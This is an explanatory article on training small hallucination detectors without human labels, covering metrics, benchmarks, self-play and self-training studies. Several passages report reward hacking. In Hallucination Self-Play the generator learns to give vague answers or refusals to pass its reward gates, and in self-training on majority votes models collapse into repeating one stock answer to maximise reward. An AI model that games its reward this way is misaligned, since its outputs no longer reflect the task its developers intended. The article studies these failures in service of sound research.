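# Training small models to detect hallucinations without human labels

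## Detectors, frontier judges and what counts as a human label

Large language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact or in the material the user supplied. A hallucination detector is a second model that checks the first one's output for hallucinations, and some detectors mark the exact words at fault. The leading general-purpose models do this well with only a written instruction, and a model used this way is called a frontier judge.

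Frontier judges cost money on every call. A small model might replace them, and the natural way to train one is on human labels, which are people's judgements of whether a text contains a hallucination. Such labels are scarce, so researchers have turned to training small detectors on data that language models write or label. It is unclear whether these detectors can match frontier judges, and at what point training without human labels stops helping.

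### Two kinds of hallucination

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize this document: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to that year's World's Fair. Gustave Eiffel's company designed and built it." The summary contains three claims.

- Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. The document supports this.
- The tower opened in 1899. The document contradicts this.
- The tower was the tallest structure in the world until 1930. This is true, but the document has nothing on the subject.

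A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that the supplied document contradicts or does not support. The wrong date and the height record are both hallucinations by that standard. A factuality hallucination is a claim that is false about the world, regardless of the document, so only the wrong date is one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the field the same way. The two standards also give different results when the document itself is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context.

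*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the difference between faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not entail. It fails the factual-correctness test if it contains at least one claim that the reference text contradicts, or one specific, checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) that is false. Any text fails to entail far more claims than it contradicts, and true but unsupported claims fail only the faithfulness test.

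*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews competing definitions and distinguishes factuality, which must be tested against an outside source of truth, from faithfulness, which can be tested against the evidence already supplied. Faithfulness is the more promising target for a small detector, because a model with little world knowledge can still compare two texts. In older work, "intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the source and "extrinsic" ones add to it, but some newer work uses "extrinsic" to mean unsupported by the model's training data.

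### Why a small detector, and why so few labels

The main argument for a small detector is its lower cost. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that each break down into 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 model calls per biography. For a test set of about 13,000 claims, the paper reports a cost of $107 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and $0.24 with a detector that has 770 million parameters.

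The saving depends on which judge the detector replaces. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FaithLens* that judging about 1,200 examples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with their own 8-billion-parameter detector. But it cost only $1.20 with DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, with reasoning switched on. The detector's twelvefold saving over DeepSeek-V3.2 is still real, but much smaller than the 400-fold saving of 2024.

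A detector that fits on one graphics card is also fast enough to check a reply before the user sees it. It can run on an organisation's own machines, so a hospital or law firm need not send confidential records to an outside company. Developers training a chatbot to be more faithful also need verdicts on a very large number of draft answers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes getting that many verdicts from large models as impractical.

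Human labels are scarce because checking text for hallucinations is slow, skilled work. In *MiniCheck*, three of the researchers took about 1 minute 40 seconds per claim on short passages. Seo and colleagues took about four minutes per claim when strong models disagreed with the existing label. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field at $25 an hour, and two of them read every response. At that wage and those speeds, two readings cost about $1.40 to $3.30 per label, not counting the time spent settling disagreements. Most of what models write is correct, so annotators also have to read a lot of text for each error they find.

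Synthetic hallucinations, errors that a person or model writes on purpose, are far cheaper, but Niu and colleagues warn that they can differ substantially from the errors that models make while trying to answer correctly. According to *MiniCheck*, most collections of these natural errors are large enough only for testing.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose people have marked 20 of 100 responses as hallucinated and the other 80 as clean. A detector flags 24 of them. Fifteen of the flags are correct, nine are false alarms, and the detector misses five hallucinations.

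Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15/24, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 15/20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 68.2%

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector with high recall but low precision still gets a low F1. A detector that flagged all 100 responses would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of only 33%.

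Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and clean classes. The detector labelled 76 responses clean and was right about 71 of them, so its precision on clean text is 71/76 (93.4%), its recall is 71/80 (88.8%) and its F1 is 91.0%. Averaging that with the 68.2% for hallucinated text gives a macro-F1 of 79.6%. Some papers instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on the two classes, which is 81.9% here.

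So the same set of verdicts can score 68, 80 or 82 depending on the measure. F1 also depends on how many responses in the test set contain hallucinations. If half of them did, and the detector kept the same rates of hits and false alarms, its F1 would rise from 68% to about 81%. An F1 from one test is therefore not directly comparable with a macro-F1 from another. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own RAGTruth scores in *Hallucination Self-Play*, where they report both measures on different versions of the data.

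### The two main test sets

RAGTruth is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a model answers from them. Niu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 responses. The tasks covered 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 943 news articles to summarize, and 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues to describe from structured data and customer reviews (the "data-to-text" task). Annotators marked the exact span of every hallucination and recorded whether it conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and whether it was evident or subtle. True statements count as hallucinations if the source does not support them, as when a response correctly says that a restaurant takes credit cards but the source does not mention payment. An extra tag lets users set such cases aside.

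By this standard, 43.1% of the responses contain at least one hallucination, but the share ranges from 29.1% in question answering to 68.6% in data-to-text. Because the tasks differ this much, it matters how a study combines them. Niu and colleagues pool all responses into one F1 score, while Yang and colleagues average three separate F1 scores. The detector that Niu and colleagues trained scores 78.7 when pooled and would score 71.8 when averaged, so the two papers' headline numbers are not directly comparable, even though both are called "RAGTruth F1".

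The test set has 450 tasks, 150 of each kind, with six responses to each, for a total of 2,700 responses. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the remaining 15,090 responses as training data. All six models date from 2023, and the weaker ones made most of the errors. GPT-4 hallucinated in 406 of its 2,965 responses, and Mistral-7B in 1,953.

LLM-AggreFact gathers existing datasets into one format. Each item has a document, a claim, and a yes-or-no label for whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* introduced it with the ten datasets below. The project's page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now lists an eleventh, RAGTruth.

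| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-line news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of broadcast interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
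| REVEAL | Steps in models' chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to lay questions | 1,911 | 41% |

Models wrote all the claims except those in WiCE, which people wrote. The compilers left out datasets with deliberately inserted errors because they wanted to test for errors that models actually make. When a dataset had a label for partial support, they generally counted it as unsupported. They score by balanced accuracy because the share of unsupported claims varies widely across datasets.

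Several recent papers, including those by Si and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, use a much smaller version. To make it, Seo and colleagues drew about 100 claims from each of the eleven datasets, half of them supported, then corrected or removed the labels they found wrong or ambiguous. That left 983 claims, between 83 and 93 per dataset, which they score by macro-F1. For a detector that is right 85% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about two points either way on the whole set and about seven on a single dataset, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

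### Two questions about supervision

How much a detector's good score proves depends on whether its training used human hallucination labels and whether it used output from a stronger model. The phrase "no human labels" leaves both unclear, because it can describe at least four different situations.

- There are no labels at all. A model writes hallucinations when told to and faithful answers when told to, and a copy of it learns to tell the two apart. The instruction doubles as the label.
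- Human-written answers serve as a check. A quiz dataset gives "1889" as the answer, and a program treats any reply without "1889" in it as hallucinated. Nobody labelled a hallucination, but people wrote the answer key.
- Training starts from seed labels. People label a small set of responses, the detector learns from those, and it then continues on pseudo-labels, which are verdicts that a model assigns and the training treats as true.
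- A stronger model supplies the labels. A frontier model judges 50,000 claims and a small model learns to reproduce its verdicts, a process known as distillation. The team behind the detector labels nothing, although plenty of human judgement went into the frontier model.

Published descriptions do not clearly separate these cases. Yang and colleagues say their method works "without external supervision", but both versions of their detector use RAGTruth's human labels. One version starts from those labels, and the other uses them to select its first training examples. Both also use human-written quiz answers to help check their synthetic data. The phrase is accurate if it refers only to rationales, the reasoning that a detector writes before its verdict, because no person or stronger model wrote those. Si and colleagues describe training "without human efforts", and their explanations came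 from DeepSeek-V3.2.

The best detector in *MiniCheck* is a borderline case. It was trained on 14,000 examples built with OpenAI's models and 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from a passage. They weren't looking for hallucinations, but the judgement is nearly the same, so it seems fairer to record these human labels than to count the detector as free of them.

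Human labels can also influence a detector through the choice of cutoff. Many detectors output a score, and someone has to decide how low a score counts as a hallucination. When the same researchers used human-labelled examples to set a separate cutoff for each dataset in LLM-AggreFact, the average balanced accuracy of SummaC-CV, an older detector, rose from 62.1 to 71.3 with no change to the model's weights.

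### Three yardsticks for a ceiling

A method's ceiling is the highest accuracy it can reach through training without new human labels. Whether that ceiling is high or low depends on which of three comparisons is used.

The cleanest comparison for a detector trained without human labels is the same small model trained on human labels, since only the source of the labels changes. It can also be the hardest to beat. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth's labels, it reached an F1 of 78.7 on the test portion, while GPT-4-turbo with a prompt reached 63.4. Part of that lead probably came from learning the annotators' conventions, which thousands of examples convey better than a prompt does. This comparison is unavailable for most of LLM-AggreFact, because the datasets have little or no human-labelled training data.

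Papers more often compare their detector with the best frontier judge. This is the comparison that matters to a buyer, but the best judge changes over time, so a detector that matched GPT-4 in 2024 may not match the judges of 2026. A judge's performance also depends on its prompt. Seo and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples improved eleven of the twelve general-purpose models they tried.

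The remaining yardstick is agreement between human annotators, which people in the field often treat as a limit that no model can pass. It is not one. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) separates how often annotators agree with each other, which researchers can observe, from how often each annotator is right, which they cannot. If two annotators are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

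p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, they agree on 82% of binary labels. A detector that is right 85% of the time would then score above their agreement rate but still be less accurate than either annotator. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue the same point from simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a confusing claim tends to mislead both annotators. When it does, their agreement overstates their accuracy.

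Agreement also varies widely with the task. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but on only 78.8% of spans. Valjakka and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 for labelling the factual correctness of short answers. On the disputed claims that Seo and colleagues selected for review, agreement was 52.4%. *MiniCheck* gives a more direct estimate of how accurately one careful reader can label. Three researchers labelled 80 synthetic examples separately, then settled their differences. Their individual labels matched the settled ones 85% of the time on one type of example and 88% on the other. These rates may overstate their accuracy, because each researcher helped decide the settled labels.

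## Self-play experiments: one model writes hallucinations, its twin learns to catch them

A model can write thousands of synthetic hallucinations, but a detector trained on them soon learns that model's patterns. Once the detector catches nearly every hallucination, it learns very little from more examples. Self-play is meant to avoid this by also training the model that writes the hallucinations. One copy of a model (the generator) writes hallucinations, another copy (the detector) tries to catch them, and the generator gets a higher reward for errors that are harder to catch.

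Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, and researchers have since applied self-play to mathematics and code. In these domains, the rules of the game or a computer program can determine who was right, but hallucinations have no equivalent check. When the detector accepts an answer as faithful, it may have missed an error, or the generator may not have written one. Much of the design of Hallucination Self-Play, the most direct test of self-play for hallucination detection so far, is meant to distinguish these two cases.

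### The two roles and the cold start

The generator and the detector start from the same base model. Yang and colleagues ran the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The detector reads a document and a response and lists the hallucinated spans. An empty list marks the response as faithful. The generator reads a question and some passages and writes a plausible wrong answer. It starts with no extra training, only a prompt that doesn't specify which error to make.

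The detector needs some training before self-play begins, called a cold start. One version outputs only a list of spans and learns by imitating RAGTruth's human annotations. The other writes a rationale first. RAGTruth has no rationales to imitate, so Yang and colleagues had the base model write several for each response and kept those whose spans covered everything the annotators had marked. The model then trained on the rationales they kept.

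The detector flags too little, with a precision of 79.6 and a recall of 59.1. One might expect the opposite, because this filter, as described, rejects misses but allows false alarms. Perhaps the base model rarely found every span in the harder responses, so few of them entered the training data.

After the cold start the roles take turns. One round has four steps:

1. The detector stays frozen while the generator trains on its feedback.
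2. The improved generator, now frozen, writes a new batch of hallucinated answers. A program keeps those that the old detector catches some of the time.
3. The base model writes faithful answers to balance the batch, and a program discards those that disagree with the known correct answer.
4. The detector trains on the mixture. It earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Each training stage uses 10,000 samples. The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take more than one Wikipedia passage to answer. Its human-written answers are mostly a few words long, unlike a chatbot's replies, so the base model has to write the faithful examples. The detector outputs spans, but its reward covers only its yes-or-no verdict because a small generator can't reliably mark which of its own words are false.

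### The generator's reward

To score an answer, the frozen detector judges it ten times, with enough randomness for the verdicts to vary. If c is the share of tries on which the detector flags the answer, the reward is

r = 0 if c = 0, and r = 1 − c otherwise

A hallucination scores 0 if the detector catches it in all ten tries, because it is too easy. It scores 0.7 if the detector catches it three times, and 0.9, the maximum, if the detector catches it once. An answer that the detector never catches also scores 0, because it may not be a hallucination, and training on it could teach the detector to flag faithful text.

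This gives the generator a definite target. If the detector catches a particular error with probability p on each try, the average reward for writing it is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰

The second term is the probability of ten misses in a row, which would turn a reward of 1 into 0. The expression peaks at about 0.70 when p is about 0.23, so the generator's average reward is highest for hallucinations that the detector catches slightly less than one time in four.

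The catch rate alone can't distinguish a subtle error from a faithful answer that the detector occasionally flags by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore added two gates, and an answer must pass at least one to earn its reward. An answer passes the missing-answer gate if it doesn't contain HotpotQA's correct answer. A program checks for matching text, and the base model checks for aliases. An answer passes the new-name gate if it contains a name, date or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages. An answer that fails both gates has its reward multiplied by −1.

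The generator then learned another shortcut, refusing the question or answering it vaguely. Vague answers don't contain the correct answer, so they pass the missing-answer gate without asserting anything false. Asked when a chemist died, a model might reply that he was active in the mid-19th century. A keyword search now checks for refusals and the base model checks for evasive answers. The generator receives a reward of −1 if either check flags its response.

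The Eiffel Tower document from the previous section shows how these rules treat different answers. It gives 1889 as the opening year and names Gustave Eiffel's company as the builder. Suppose the question is when the tower opened.

| Generator's answer | Hallucinated? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It opened in 1899. | Yes | Eligible for reward, because 1889 is missing |
| It opened in 1889, and Thomas Edison designed it. | Yes | Eligible, because Edison is a new name |
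| It opened some time in the nineteenth century. | No | Passes a gate, but should count as evasive and earn −1 |
| It opened in 1889. | No | Fails both gates |
| It opened in 1889, and Gustave Eiffel's company opposed building it. | Yes | Fails both gates |

The answer in the last row gets the date right but invents a relation between things the document mentions. Although this is a faithfulness hallucination, it fails both gates. The rules therefore steer the generator away from such errors, and few of them will appear in the detector's training data.

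### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Both roles learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes eight outputs for the same prompt and receives a reward for each. Training makes the outputs that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In standard GRPO, an output's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

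Suppose the detector judges one response eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right attempts each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. The update raises the probability of every word in the right attempts, including the rationale, and lowers it for the wrong ones. A cap limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty reduces its drift from the starting version.

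If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. That is why training uses only the hallucinations that the old detector sometimes catches. Nobody grades the rationale, so bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict gets the same reinforcement as good reasoning.

### Results on RAGTruth

The table gives F1 on RAGTruth's three tasks and their average. All the detectors in it started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

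| Detector or judge | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With rationales, after the cold start | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
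| GPT-4o with reasoning | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 74.5 |
| Without rationales, trained on human labels | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| The same, after one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |

After three rounds, the detector with rationales averages 0.2 points below GPT-4o, and Yang and colleagues call the two comparable. The small detector leads by 8.8 points on question answering, the task it was trained on, but trails by 4.1 on summaries and 5.2 on data-to-text. It raises fewer false alarms (precision of 77.2 against 68.3) but misses more hallucinations (recall of 72.4 against 83.1), so GPT-4o is still the better choice for a user who wants to catch as many errors as possible.

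GPT-4o is also a weak baseline. It dates from 2024, and its score depends heavily on the prompt, falling to 66.2 without reasoning. However, the detector beat DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger and newer model, which scored 72.8 with reasoning.

The gains shrink quickly, from 0.9 points in round 2 to 0.5 in round 3. If later gains kept shrinking at that rate, the score would level off near 75. Two gains are weak evidence for a ceiling, especially without a measure of variation across repeated training runs, but nothing in the results suggests that the score after a tenth round would be very different from the score after the third.

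The same base model reaches 78.9 when trained to imitate RAGTruth's human labels, without rationales or self-play. The self-play detector scores 4.6 points lower, and this is the most important comparison for judging label-free training. About three quarters of the gap comes from data-to-text, where the self-play detector is 10.1 points behind. On summaries it is slightly ahead. The study doesn't break the errors down by type, but the detector plausibly has more trouble with the annotators' conventions than with comparing texts.

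## Self-labelling experiments: a model trains on its own verdicts, round after round

In Hallucination Self-Play, most labels follow from what the program prompted the model to write. In self-training, a detector instead labels ordinary answers from other models, and a new detector trains on those pseudo-labels. The training set then contains natural errors, but some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and there is no outside check to identify them.

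*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong result of this kind. The researchers started with seed labels for about 12,000 sentences, added pseudo-labels for about 810,000 more, and trained a 7-billion-parameter detector that scored above GPT-4.

### One round of ANAH-v2

The detector reads a question, a reference document and one sentence of an answer. It first decides whether the sentence contains a checkable fact. If so, it copies out the parts of the document that bear on the sentence, compares them with the sentence, and labels the sentence clean, contradictory or unverifiable. Both contradictory and unverifiable sentences count as hallucinations, so the detector looks for faithfulness errors.

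A round of self-training has four steps:

1. Open-weight models write new answers, some with the reference document in view and some without it.
2. The current detector judges each sentence 32 times, with enough randomness for its outputs to vary.
3. The most common verdict becomes the pseudo-label. Among the outputs that gave this verdict, a program keeps the one whose quoted passage most resembles the others.
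4. A new detector trains on all the labels so far, old and new together, and replaces the current one.

Gu and colleagues present this as a case of expectation maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing missing data and fitting a model to the guesses.

The seed labels come from ANAH, an earlier dataset by some of the same researchers. GPT-4 drafted those labels and people corrected them, so training initially relied on both human corrections and a stronger model. The detector produced every later label.

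### What a vote can fix

Suppose a detector judges a sentence five times, and each verdict has an 80% chance of being right. If the verdicts are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 94%

Now suppose the detector always gets four sentences out of five right and always gets the fifth wrong, because it misreads the same phrase every time. Its average accuracy is still 80%, but all five votes on a given sentence are identical, so the majority is also right 80% of the time. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each independent verdict on a sentence has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

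*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two ways a vote can fail. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss that answer. Taking more samples helps only with the second problem.

ANAH-v2's first detector is right on 81.7% of test sentences when it reads each one once. If its errors were independent across readings, a vote over 32 readings would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.8% of the time, so the detector makes most of its mistakes consistently, and a larger vote would not correct them.

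### Three stages of results

Stage 1 trains on the seed labels alone. Stage 2 adds answers to the same questions from 13 more models, and stage 3 adds new topics. The accuracies are for a held-out part of ANAH.

| Stage | Topics | Responses | Labelled sentences | Accuracy, one reading | Accuracy, vote of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 2,798 | 12,188 | 81.67 | 84.85 |
| 2 | 800 | 46,006 | 209,241 | 85.15 | 88.18 |
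| 3 | 3,172 | 196,930 | 822,520 | 88.03 | 89.55 |

GPT-4 scores 86.97 on the same test, so the detector passes it at stage 2 with voting and at stage 3 without.

The last two columns suggest how the method works. With one reading, the stage 2 and stage 3 detectors each do about as well as the previous stage's detector did with 32. Each round of training seems to teach the detector to match the previous vote in a single reading, and a new vote then improves on that. The gain from voting shrinks from 3.2 points to 3.0 to 1.5. On that pattern, a fourth detector would score about 89.5 with one reading and perhaps a point more with voting. Gu and colleagues stopped at three stages, so they did not find where the scores stop improving.

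The rise in accuracy from stage 1 to stage 3 is fairly convincing, but the final lead over GPT-4 is less so. The test set probably has 660 sentences, because all the accuracies reported for the paper's own detectors are multiples of 1/660. If so, the rise is 31 sentences, and the lead over GPT-4 is 17 with voting and 7 without. The margin of error on a single score is about 2.3 points either way, or about 15 sentences. However, the test labels probably favour GPT-4, because it drafted them and people tended to leave its drafts unchanged.

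Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the pseudo-labels came from single readings instead of votes, stage 2 accuracy fell from 88.2 to 84.2 and stage 3 accuracy from 89.6 to 88.2. Training the existing detector further on only the new data gave accuracies of 85.9 at stage 2 and 86.5 at stage 3.

In the most informative test, the stage 1 detector labelled all the new text, including the text added in stage 3. The resulting detector scored 86.4, lower than the stage 2 detector, which had trained on a quarter as much text. Adding about 600,000 sentences labelled by the weaker stage 1 detector apparently did slightly more harm than good, while the same sentences helped when the stage 2 detector labelled them.

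### How much the seed labels contributed

Gu and colleagues also tried the detector on two outside datasets, HaluEval in English and HalluQA in Chinese, without training on either.

| Detector or judge | HaluEval | HalluQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 65.05 | 62.81 |
| ANAH-v2, stage 1 | 79.85 | 91.74 |
| ANAH-v2, stage 2 | 81.24 | 92.63 |
| ANAH-v2, stage 3 | 81.54 | 94.44 |

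The stage 1 detector, trained without pseudo-labels, was already 15 points ahead of GPT-4 on HaluEval and 29 points ahead on HalluQA. Self-training added 1.7 and 2.7 points, about a tenth of the final lead in each case. Gu and colleagues give no score for the base model before training, so it is unclear how much of the remaining lead came from the seed labels.

GPT-4's scores here are also a weak baseline. KnowHalu, a method that leads a model through several checking steps, raised the HaluEval score of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 61.0 to 80.7 with no extra training. That is within a point of the final ANAH-v2 detector's score, so much of GPT-4's deficit on this dataset may come from its prompt.

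Self-training produced modest gains for about $4,100 in computing. Gu and colleagues estimate that labelling all the responses as ANAH did, with GPT-4 drafts and human corrections, would have cost $177,000.

### OPDAI: no labelled training set

SemEval Task 6, a 2024 competition, tested whether detectors could do without seed labels. The organisers released 60,000 unlabelled outputs from models that were writing definitions, translating or paraphrasing. They also released labelled examples, 80 for trial and 1,000 for validation, and kept 3,000 for the final test. They identified the model behind each output in only one of the two tracks.

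*OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry from the Chinese games company NetEase. The team compared nine open-weight models on the validation examples and chose one with 14 billion parameters as the main labeller. Eight worked examples, a better instruction and a request for reasoning raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 79.2% on the track without model names. It then labelled the 60,000 outputs. A program discarded any output if the labeller's verdict varied under different sampling settings or if other strong models gave a different verdict, and it also balanced the two classes.

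Training on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a smaller model, from 65.5% to 80.6%. The 14-billion-parameter labeller did not improve, going from 79.2% to 78.0% on one track and from 80.4% to 79.6% on the other. With about 500 validation examples per track, drops this small are well within the noise. The labels therefore appear to have brought the weaker model up to the labeller's level without making the labeller better or worse.

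The agreement filter may explain this. It removes the examples the labeller is uncertain about, which are the ones it could learn most from. The remaining examples are those it already labels confidently, including any that all the models mislabel in the same way. ANAH-v2 has no such filter and keeps a label for every sentence, however close the vote.

The final OPDAI system combined several fine-tuned detectors by merging their weights and averaging their predictions. On the track without model names, it scored 83.6% against GPT-4's 74.1% and finished second. On the other track, it scored 80.5% against 75.6% and finished fourth. Wei and colleagues trained the detectors without human labels, but they took the worked examples from the 80 labelled trial items and used the 1,000 validation labels to choose the base model and the best version of each detector.

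### Majority votes as the only reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on mathematical reasoning using test questions without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then uses 32 of these solutions, with a reward of 1 for each whose final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 for the others. The pseudo-labels change as the model trains, unlike those in ANAH-v2, which stay fixed during each round.

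The table shows accuracy on two of the four test sets, before and after training. MATH-500 consists of competition problems, and GPQA of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
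| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On AMC, another set of competition problems, the smallest model trained on its own votes and ended more than 20 points above its original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 7 three times, 12 twice and five other numbers once each. The vote picks 7. The three 7s and the two 12s get the wrong rewards, but the five other answers correctly earn 0, so half the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of very hard problems, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

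A detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts has no such protection. If the majority wrongly calls a sentence faithful, every attempt that agrees earns 1 and every attempt that catches the error earns 0, so every reward for that sentence is wrong. The share of correct rewards therefore can't exceed the share of correct labels. Multiple-choice questions have nearly the same weakness, and the average gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, was 2.4 points, against 24.4 on MATH-500. GPQA also requires knowledge that small models lack, so the question format may not explain the whole gap. The comparison still suggests that a detector would gain much less from this method than a mathematics model does.

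Even the mathematics gains are hard to interpret. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is not yet settled when label-free training works. It cites evidence that some gains arise because the test questions were in the model's original training data, and that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen what a model already does.

### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for longer and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. On two of the three problem sets they used, the two versions had about equal peak scores. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the self-trained version kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then deteriorated sharply. Its peak was about 75% of the final performance of the version trained on correct answers,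 which kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the self-trained version peaked before it had seen 60% of the problems.

The reward depends only on agreement, so the surest way for the model to earn it is to give the same answer every time. When test accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and the model began to write near-random text followed by one stock answer to almost any problem. A 3-billion-parameter model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also learned to repeat one answer on science questions. By step 846 its reasoning could reach the correct 68.4 grams of sugar for a solution, yet it gave 0 as the final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and earned full reward both times. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this kind of reward pushes the model towards certainty in whichever answer it already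 favours, even if that answer is wrong.

For a detector, the equivalent shortcut is to label every response faithful. If 80% of responses are faithful, such a detector agrees with itself perfectly, earns full reward and scores 80% accuracy, but catches no hallucinations. The shortcut is probably easier to learn than in mathematics, because the detector already labels most responses faithful when training starts.

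Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Stop early. Performance on all the test sets peaked at about the same step, and the correct answers to 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find it.
- Freeze the labels. When the original model supplied all the pseudo-labels before training began, training stayed stable and performed about as well as with constantly updated labels.
- Train on the easiest third of the problems, as judged by how strongly the original model's votes agreed. The collapse did not appear in three passes through the data, and performance was comparable to training on correct answers for all of DAPO. This remedy needs no labels.

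ANAH-v2 has two safeguards of this kind. A frozen detector assigns the labels before each round of training, and the seed labels stay in the training data throughout. These safeguards may explain why it improved at every stage, although three rounds of ordinary training are also a much easier test than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

### When the model writes the questions too

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took away the questions as well as the answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another copy, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

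1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This is highest when half the answers agree. Out of 8,000 candidate problems, the Solver trains only on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree, with the most common answer as the label. The method therefore avoids questions that are too easy to teach the Solver anything, but it selects questions on which a vote is unreliable.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.9. But VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, checked against a strong model such as GPT-4, dropped from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Performance peaked in round 1 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and in round 3 for the 4-billion-parameter model, then fell for both.

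The larger model kept improving while its labels became less accurate, which fits the "lucky hit" explanation. A detector could tolerate fewer wrong labels, because if the labels were 63% accurate, 37% of its training examples would have the wrong verdict.

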